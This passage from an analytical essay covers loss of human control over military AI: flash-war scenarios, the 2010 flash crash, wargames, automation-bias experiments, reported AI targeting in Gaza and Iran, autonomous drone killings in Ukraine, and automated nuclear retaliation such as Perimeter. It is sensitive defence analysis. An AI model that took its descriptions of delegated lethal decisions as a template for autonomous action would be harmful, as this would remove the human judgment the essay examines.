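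Humans may lose control of a conflict even without fully autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US officers, wrote a fictional history in which neither America nor China has deployed such weapons, but their leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange after a flash war that nobody can quite explain. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), leaders show toughness during negotiations by programming stricter "red lines" into their drone fleets. One violation triggers an automatic attack, which crosses another line, and leaders who try to reverse the process look weak at home. Both stories are invented and are not evidence of how likely such a war is. The second does identify an obstacle other than reaction time, since leaders may have time to stop the attacks but not dare to.

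### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have already had an accident of this kind. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when prices were already unsteady, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' joint report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It therefore sold faster as trading volume rose.

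High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then began to trade them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to the regulators' report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. All of these trades counted towards trading volume. The index contract fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. Duffy (2010), who ran the exchange's parent company, told the US Senate that the last 12.75 points of the fall, more than 1 per cent, took about half a second.

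At that moment an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract recovered its losses within 23 minutes. Meanwhile, the turmoil had spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their levels a few minutes earlier. CME Group (2010), the exchange's parent company, said that its safeguards "operated as designed". The selling program also worked as designed, selling at the rate its owner had chosen.

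*Preventing a flash war*, an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, uses the 2010 flash crash as a warning for military AI and calls high-frequency trading its primary driver. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of individual accounts, found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. Their finding has better evidence behind it, but it is no more reassuring for armed forces, because it means a system can collapse without a single reckless participant to identify and remove.

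Machine combat would be harder to stop than runaway trading. The five-second pause worked because one exchange could impose it on every trader at once, under rules they had all accepted. Two countries at war have no such authority above them. If one side's weapons pause and the other's do not, the side that pauses may lose its ships. Damage in war is also permanent, whereas the exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades of that afternoon. The essay proposes a treaty requiring all military AI to have circuit breakers, which would trip when an agreed measure of escalation rose too fast. It concedes that an aggressor might keep its attacks just below the threshold.

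Physical combat is slower than trading, though. A trading computer can send a thousand orders in a second, while a drone has to fly to its target and a ship that has fired its missiles must reload. Between forces hundreds of kilometres apart, even a fully automatic exchange of fire would take minutes or hours. A government would have some time to intervene, but it would have none in a clash between patrol boats within sight of each other, and perhaps none in an exchange of cyberattacks.

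### Wargames with autonomous systems

Researchers have no real case to study, so they have used war games. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, described an early one in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players handled a crisis between states that had conventional weapons as well as AI and autonomous systems, and they could choose how autonomous their own systems were. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals that the opponent wanted to de-escalate.

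The players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve. Switching a fleet to a more autonomous mode tells the rival that the fleet's commanders may be unable to stop its next move, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. If both sides do this, they deliberately give up control when they need it most, and switching back looks like retreat. The signal may work less well outside a game, because a real rival cannot see the setting.

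RAND calls the study exploratory and asks for more games. One wargame can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but not how often it would happen. The outcome also depends on how the designers assumed future machines would behave. If they assumed machines that act fast and follow instructions literally, unintended escalation is not very surprising. In the same study, crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, but replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment.

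Later games have examined narrower questions. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in battles between company-sized American and opposing forces, which tested fighting performance rather than escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, a much stronger design than a single game. But these games tested how people behave when they are unsure about a rival's machines, not what happens when the machines react to each other. Other researchers have had language models play the leaders, which tests the models' judgement more than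 their speed.

### Which tasks need machine speed

Scharre's larger worry is that the rest of war will become as fast as missile defence. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, describes a "battlefield singularity", a tipping point at which AI has replaced people in much of the military and the fighting has become too fast and complex for people to follow. Robert Work, who had warned that rivals might be more willing to delegate decisions to machines, asked how the United States would respond if those machines made bad decisions faster.

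A defender could often take more time when the incoming weapons are slower. An operator who can check three supersonic missiles can check 50 slow drones over the same distance. Hawley's early work on the Patriot supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army first fielded the system, it told crews not to use that mode. The Army came to rely on it only after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriots had to stop ballistic missiles. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* still distinguishes ballistic missiles from slower aircraft and cruise missiles. But it also recommends rules that would allow faster responses to the slower threats, so the pressure Scharre describes is real.

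Some of the urgency comes from people's expectations rather than from the weapons. In the flash-war essay's scenario, an AI system reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of Polish and Lithuanian territory between Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and commanders have only minutes to respond. But the gap is about 65 kilometres wide, and a tank column moving at 30 kilometres an hour needs more than two hours to cross it. Commanders would have to respond within minutes to the air and missile strikes that came with such an invasion, but they would have longer to decide whether to counter-attack.

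Where there really is no time to decide during combat, people can decide beforehand what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Such limits would probably have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry wanted the software's criteria to fit the missiles Iraq was known to have, and the Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. Limits can also stop two systems from escalating, even if only one side adopts them. If one navy's vessels respond with at most half the force they receive, and a rival's respond with 1.5 times the force they receive, each side's fire falls by at least a quarter every round and the exchange dies out.

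Limits only work if the people in charge understand them. Keeping the launchers on standby was a sensible precaution, but it failed because an officer did not realise what lifting it would do. Limits also carry a risk, because a vessel that answers with half the force it receives will lose to an enemy that means to sink it. A navy can accept that risk on a peacetime patrol, when an accident is more likely than a deliberate attack, and remove the limit once a war has begun. The decision is hard in a crisis short of war, when an officer has to judge within minutes whether the first shot was an accident.

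## How human approval of strikes becomes nominal

Most attacks allow more time for human review than missile defence does. An analyst reviewing a proposed strike on a house may have minutes or even hours, because the house will not move. But the analyst can still approve the strike without exercising much judgment.

Ordinary working conditions can make human approval of strikes nominal. Software may propose targets faster than the staff can examine them. It may score each target without giving reasons, leaving the reviewer nothing to check the score against. If superiors want more strikes, a reviewer may have to justify rejecting a target but not approving one. If jamming cuts the link after launch, an approval given an hour earlier covers whatever the weapon finds when it arrives.

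Software can remove some of the reviewer's options before the reviewer sees anything. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which the software shows one best target and has already filtered out the rest. A careful commander can correct for automation bias by studying the alternatives, but the triage trap leaves none to study. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* explains that people also overlook what software fails to flag. An analyst who relies on software to flag nearby schools may not look for one that it missed.

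### A hundred targets in 33 minutes

Suppose the software proposes 100 targets and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each, or about 33 minutes in total. If 10 of the targets are wrong and the reviewer catches two of them while rejecting no correct ones, 98 strikes go ahead and eight of them are wrong. A person has approved every strike, but the review has changed the outcome for only two targets and reduced the share of wrong strikes from 10 per cent to 8.2 per cent.

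At ten minutes per target, the same list would take one reviewer 16 hours and 40 minutes, or would need 30 reviewers to finish in 33 minutes. The extra time helps only if reviewers use it to make a better check. A reviewer who only confirms that the target is an adult man will not discover in ten minutes that he is a plumber and not a fighter. A better check requires the evidence behind the software's proposal, the skill to interpret it and the authority to drop the target.

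Better software makes fewer errors, but each one is harder for the reviewer to catch. At about 20 seconds per target, a reviewer meets an error about every three minutes if one target in ten is wrong. If one in a thousand is wrong, the reviewer meets an error every five and a half hours, after approving hundreds of correct targets in a row. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of earlier research which found that people miss more errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. The total number of wrong strikes may still fall, but the reviewer contributes less and less to that reduction.

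### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how far people rely on AI advice in a simple military task. The 9,000 adults who took part came from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had to tell from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

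Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The modelled rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge apparently makes people overconfident in AI. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

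These differences are modest, and switching was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The design may also understate automation bias, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A targeting officer usually sees the machine's proposal first and so has no earlier opinion to defend.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants could verify the answer by eye in the easier rounds. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2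 per cent for civilians. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make excessive distrust a far bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high, because the cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI confirmed an answer that was already correct. The lower rate of following wrong advice is more reliable, but it comes from student volunteers who did ten quick rounds and may not hold for officers at the end of a long shift.

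*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a military decision-support system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security expert Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*. They found no automation bias. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was largest when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

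This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers naturally defer to machines, although Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limits. Explanations made the participants more willing to approve the software's proposals, which is an improvement only if the proposals deserve approval. An experiment also can't easily reproduce weeks of pressure to find more targets. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an army could order its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Even reviewers with no automation bias would then approve bad targets. The main allegation about Israel's targeting in Gaza is of this kind.

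### What is known about Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, described software that the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The investigation's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024). The software reportedly rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant (quoted in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, 2026). At its peak, it had marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

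The officers alleged that in the first weeks of the war the army let them adopt these lists without examining the intelligence behind them. According to the summary in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was male, although the army knew that about 10 per cent of the software's marks were errors. This check would catch a woman using a phone that the software had linked to a militant, but not a male civilian. If that error rate held for all 37,000 people, the software wrongly marked about 3,700, though a mark did not by itself lead to a strike.

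Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that sources also told the Guardian about pressure from superiors. Before the war, several officers would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign off on it. After it began, one source said, superiors shouted at them to "bring us more targets". Another claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval.

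The Israel Defense Forces deny most of this. The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and that its procedures require an assessment of expected civilian harm for each strike. UPI (2024) reported that an army spokesman publicly defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information. In November 2023 the army had acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an account in the AI Incident Database.

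The two sides agree that Lavender exists and that the army used it to bring together information on suspected militants, but they disagree about whether it rated people and whether analysts properly checked the results. A directive that requires checks is weak evidence that busy analysts carried them out, and six officers' accounts do not show what happened in every unit. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless the army opens its systems.

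The allegation about review time is the most doubtful. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the errors to how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Longer reviews may not have helped much if the data were poor. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

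### When leaders want more targets

In a newer +972 investigation, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel puts more of the responsibility on political leaders and argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. A summary by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), recounts a cabinet meeting 48 hours after the attacks on Gaza began. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported strikes on 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When Halevi replied that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu allegedly said he did not care about targets and told him to flatten buildings. By the 35th day, the army had announced strikes on 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day.

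The total of 15,000 comes from the army, and the account of the conversation comes from +972. If that account is accurate, individual reviewers had little control over the strikes, but the government got roughly what it wanted. Nominal approval would then be a way of carrying out a policy, not a sign that leaders had lost control of their forces. Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026) reports that 24 Israeli intelligence personnel speak about the targeting in a new documentary, *NAZA*, so more testimony may follow.

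Shereshevsky worries about the volume of strikes even when every target is lawful and every review is careful. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require them, and armies have spared many lawful targets only because they could not find or strike them all. In his example, a human-led process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. At that rate, the AI system would find more than 18,000 in a year. A reviewer who judges one target at a time is not prompted to consider whether the total destruction is more than anyone intended.

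He and a colleague, Yuval Shany, therefore suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on such software. One option is to presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow these strikes only against high-value targets. He concedes that such rules could encourage a defender to hide among civilians. He also calls the argument theoretical, because nobody knows whether a determined government would have destroyed much less without the software.

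### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

In its 2026 war against Iran, the United States reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders took minutes, according to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite. Georgia Tech (2026), drawing on the Washington Post's reporting, says that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI, and that they used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, together with Maven to find and prioritise targets.

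A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long each review took, because many people worked in parallel and planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before. Staffing is a better guide to review time. Before the war, 20 people in an American corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had each worked a 12-hour shift to handle all 1,000 targets in a day, they could have spent about 14 minutes of one person's time on each target. The actual staffing was surely different, but a force that cuts this many staff has fewer people to notice a mistake.

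Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* defends the process in which analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it, and commanders make the final decision, as Army doctrine requires. It doesn't show how well people followed this procedure during the first 24 hours. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users. It also quotes a warning that the demand for new targets grows after about two weeks of war, as planners use up their prepared list.

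*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, says that press reports have linked American military AI in Iran to serious civilian harm. These reports are reasonably good evidence of the speed and scale of the targeting, but the claim that hasty approval caused particular deaths is still an allegation. To support it, investigators would need to know whether the software proposed the target, what the reviewer saw and what a proper check would have found.

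### Attacks without approval of the individual target

In some attacks, nobody approves the individual target. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported on a Ukrainian test from two years earlier, as Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) confirms. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told the magazine that drones in "Terminator mode" had flown to the front and killed Russian soldiers. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, which adds that his company has not repeated the trial. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the test involved ten drones, took place in a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two people.

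If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the drones were fully autonomous, and people chose only the area and the time. He also said that the drones would kill everything they saw, so the only way to protect civilians was to choose an area that contained none. But the account comes from a manufacturer with an interest in showing that the product works, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed.

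The evidence is stronger for the Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because investigators had the wreckage. The New York Times reported their findings in August. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) says that the drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that is good at recognising images, and had no components for remote piloting. It is therefore fairly well established that no pilot could have steered the drone or called off the attack after launch.

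It is less clear who chose the target. Help Net Security writes that the operators sent the drone towards the area and that its AI reportedly selected the object to attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Under the American directive, the drone might count as semi-autonomous if the operators had picked out the tanks at this station, but not if they had specified only an area and a type of object. Investigators would need the drone's software and instructions as well as its hardware to settle the question.

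The way the three people died does not settle the question either. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. It apparently did not select them as targets, and an ordinary missile with a navigation fault could have killed them the same way. But a pilot with a working video link might have seen the building or the people in time to turn away. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also says that a commander who launches such a weapon is unlikely to be prosecuted for unforeseeable deaths, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. Others argue that commanders remain responsible for the precautions they take before launch.

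### Could machines do better than tired soldiers?

Defenders of these systems can reply that exhaustion and grief can distort a soldier's judgment. One of the Guardian's Israeli sources said that everyone in the unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, while the machine "did it coldly". According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot it down.

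The argument is convincing for tasks in which the answer is visible, such as telling one model of tank from another. It is weaker for deciding whether a man in a city is a fighter, because his appearance may not reveal it and fighters are rare. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 people are fighters, and the software correctly marks 90 per cent of them while wrongly marking only 1 per cent of everyone else. A developer could truthfully advertise this software as almost 99 per cent accurate, but it would mark 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians, so 35 per cent of the people on its list would be civilians.

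A lower error rate can also come with more wrong strikes. An army that makes 100 strikes with a 10 per cent error rate hits 10 wrong targets. If software halves the error rate but lets the army carry out 1,000 strikes, the army hits 50. A fault in the software can also make it misjudge every similar house until someone discovers the fault, whereas a tired analyst may misjudge only one.

Armed forces could test much of what is now in dispute by giving the same cases, with known answers, to software alone, rested analysts, analysts at the end of a 12-hour shift, and analysts using the software. They would have to count both the civilians wrongly marked as targets and the real targets missed. They could also insert false targets into a working review queue, with a safeguard to prevent any actual strike, and record how many the reviewers caught. Airport security services test screeners in a similar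 way, by adding images of weapons to baggage scans.

Real strikes would provide the most relevant data if armies kept records of the software's proposal, the evidence on the reviewer's screen, the time spent and the decision, and later established who had been at the target. They would also need to follow up a sample of rejected proposals to learn how often reviewers wrongly overrule the machine. By a standard statistical formula, distinguishing an error rate of 10 per cent from one of 8 per cent takes about 3,200 checked cases in each group. An army that strikes 15,000 targets in 35 days has plenty of cases, but learning who died in a collapsed building is harder. Outside investigators would also need access to the records, because an army that wants to show its targeting was accurate has a motive to count the dead as fighters.

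## Automated retaliation as a deliberate surrender of control

Reviewers who approve targets without checking them often lose control gradually, without anyone intending it. A government can also give up control on purpose by setting up a system that strikes back once stated conditions are met, with little or no human decision at the time. It can then let its rival know that nobody will be able to call off the strike.

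A government might give up control over retaliation to make a threat believable when carrying it out would be ruinous. A nuclear power can threaten a nuclear strike on another that invades its ally, but the invader knows that the strike would probably lead to the destruction of the country that launched it. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling described two ways around this problem. The first is commitment. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its promise to fight believable, because it can no longer retreat. The second is the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely, such as putting forces on high alert, and the rival may back down to escape the shared risk.

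*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that most ways of tying a leader's hands other than automation, such as public threats or handing launch authority to junior officers, still leave a person who must choose to launch. A computer does not take into account that a launch would be suicidal unless someone has programmed it to.

### What the threat gains and what it risks

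An attack stops being worthwhile when the probability of retaliation, multiplied by the loss it would inflict on the attacker, exceeds the gain from attacking. Suppose territory is worth 10 to the attacker and nuclear retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000. Any probability of retaliation above 1 per cent is then enough to deter. If the attacker thinks there is only a 0.5 per cent chance that the defender's leader would retaliate, the expected loss is 5 and the attack is worthwhile. If it believes there is a 90 per cent chance that a machine would retaliate, the expected loss is 900.

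The machine might also launch when nobody has attacked, with probability *q*. A rival that holds back then still faces an expected loss of *q* × *C*, so the condition for deterrence becomes (*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G*. Deterrence weakens as *q* rises, because the rival gains less by holding back. The effect is slight when *q* is small, but an erratic machine weakens deterrence a great deal and also gives the rival a motive to destroy the machine first.

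Even a small *q* adds up over time. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false launch each year has a chance of 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 per cent, of at least one in 30 years. If rivals copy it, the risk grows with the number of systems. The last column assumes that all nine nuclear-armed states have one:

| Chance of a false launch per system per year | One system, 30 years | Two systems, 30 years | Nine systems, 30 years |
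|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 45% | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 6% | 24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |

If an accidental nuclear war is as bad as a deliberate one, the machine must prevent more wars than it causes to be worth having. A state that faces a 1 in 2,000 annual chance of deliberate attack would be worse off with a machine that has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a false launch, even if the machine deterred every attack.

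Nobody knows what the real rate of false launches would be. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Operating experience could never confirm such a low rate, because even 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 a year would require about 3,000 years without a false launch. A state could reduce its exposure by switching the system on only during crises, but that is when there are more aircraft and missiles for the sensors to misread.

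### How Perimeter worked

The closest real example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers call the Dead Hand. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, describes a more limited system than the one in many accounts, which could launch the Soviet arsenal by itself. By his account, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. If the early-warning system indicated an attack, the political and military leaders could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch.

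The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Perimeter's special command missiles would then take off and transmit the launch order directly to the silos.

It is less clear how much the people in the reserve post could decide. Field (2019) writes in *Strangelove redux* that three officers deep in a bunker were to launch the command missiles. *The dead hand* (2009) draws on declassified interviews in which former Soviet officials disagree about the system. Some questioned whether it was ever fully deployed, and the interviews also raise the possibility that it was fully automatic. Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss an automatic mode, to be switched on in a "threatening period" and announced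 to the adversary. The documents show that this idea did not get enough support from the leadership and that the system never operated that way. They are better evidence than conflicting memories, so Perimeter was most likely semi-automatic, with someone in the chain of command making the final decision.

That person would have had to decide during a nuclear attack, cut off from any superior, which would have left little room for careful judgment. But Soviet officers did not always follow orders mechanically. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 missile force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake.

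The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which made it a poor deterrent against the United States. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character complains that the Soviet Union defeated the purpose of its doomsday machine by not telling anyone about it. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a different explanation of Perimeter's purpose, which two Soviet insiders, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, gave to Wired. They said the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders or, in Zheleznyakov's words, "to cool down all these hotheads". They argued that leaders could wait during an alarm if they knew that retaliation was certain.

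The secrecy fits this explanation better. Soviet leaders also had good reason to wait, because false alarms were common. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The simulated Chinese missile attack set off an alarm at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. An army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

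Perimeter may therefore have made an accidental war less likely by reducing the pressure to launch on a warning. But RAND lists the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear conflict. The system apparently still exists. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on combat duty, and mentions unconfirmed claims that its central component uses AI.

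### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave a president too little time to respond. A land-based ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from those the president had already approved and direct the forces to carry it out. Unlike Perimeter, it would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons without waiting for explosions.

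*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) added a procedure in which a newly elected president would study a range of possible attacks in peacetime and select a response to each. During an attack, the system would show the president the closest match in manual mode, or carry out the response selected for it in automatic mode. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. This option is close to the idea that Soviet leaders had declined to adopt.

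As a safeguard, they also proposed that several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, or a person would step in. If three algorithms each make an error in one case in 100, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in one case in a million. But algorithms that use the same sensor data may make the same mistake. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported several American missile launches because software had misread a signal in difficult lighting. A second kind of sensor is a much better safeguard, and the United States already uses radar to check its satellites' warnings. However, radar detects a missile later in its flight, so waiting for it uses up some of the time the system is meant to save.

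The duty officer in 1983, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, and many people credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger, because others would probably have recognised the alarm as false and the leadership would at most have sent the preliminary command. In Podvig's view, the main protection was the policy of waiting for explosions before retaliating. In automatic mode, the American proposal would give up both that protection and human judgment.

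*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes the claim that leaders are running out of time to respond to an attack. Russia's Avangard glider is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not the air base in Nebraska from which the United States commands its nuclear forces. Submarines with cruise missiles have been able to threaten Washington for decades. O'Brien adds that an automated retaliation system's information would be least reliable when it mattered most, because an adversary would feed the system's sensors false data before a war and attack them once fighting began.

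Michael Horowitz told Field that such a system would have to learn from simulated data because no country has fought a nuclear missile war. He also argued that response time matters less when a state's forces can survive an attack and retaliate afterwards. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting a first one. That is true, but their system would not intercept any missiles, so it could save American lives only by deterring the attack. The missile submarines that the United States keeps hidden at sea already provide much of that deterrence.

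An attack might still kill everyone with the authority to order those submarines to fire. O'Brien suggests cheaper remedies, such as mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. Another is the letter of last resort, a sealed instruction that a British prime minister writes for submarine commanders in case an attack destroys the government. Like Perimeter, these letters make retaliation possible after the leaders are dead, but they leave the launch to a submarine's crew. The United States has not adopted the proposal and, like Britain, France and China, has made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. However, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the head of the US nuclear command said in March 2026 that it uses AI to analyse large streams of data.

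### The Estonia experiment

No state is known to have made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

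In one version, Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, he announces that a computer will make that decision, and that Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether Britain should help cross it.

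The second and third surveys left out the sentences about who makes the final decision, because a real system might include an override. Members of the public saw only one version. The members of parliament (MPs) saw both, in random order, because there were so few of them. The automated threat had these effects compared with the ordinary one:

| Sample | Belief that Russia would launch | Willingness to cross Putin's line |
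|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher | Lower, with 20% strongly opposed compared with 11% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference, about 39% in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower |

The results only partly support the theory that automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable. In the second survey, automation made the threat more believable but had no clear effect on backing down. Among the MPs, it made backing down more likely without clearly making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about how a machine would behave, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was unprecedented.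 Both explanations are plausible, but neither was part of the original hypotheses.

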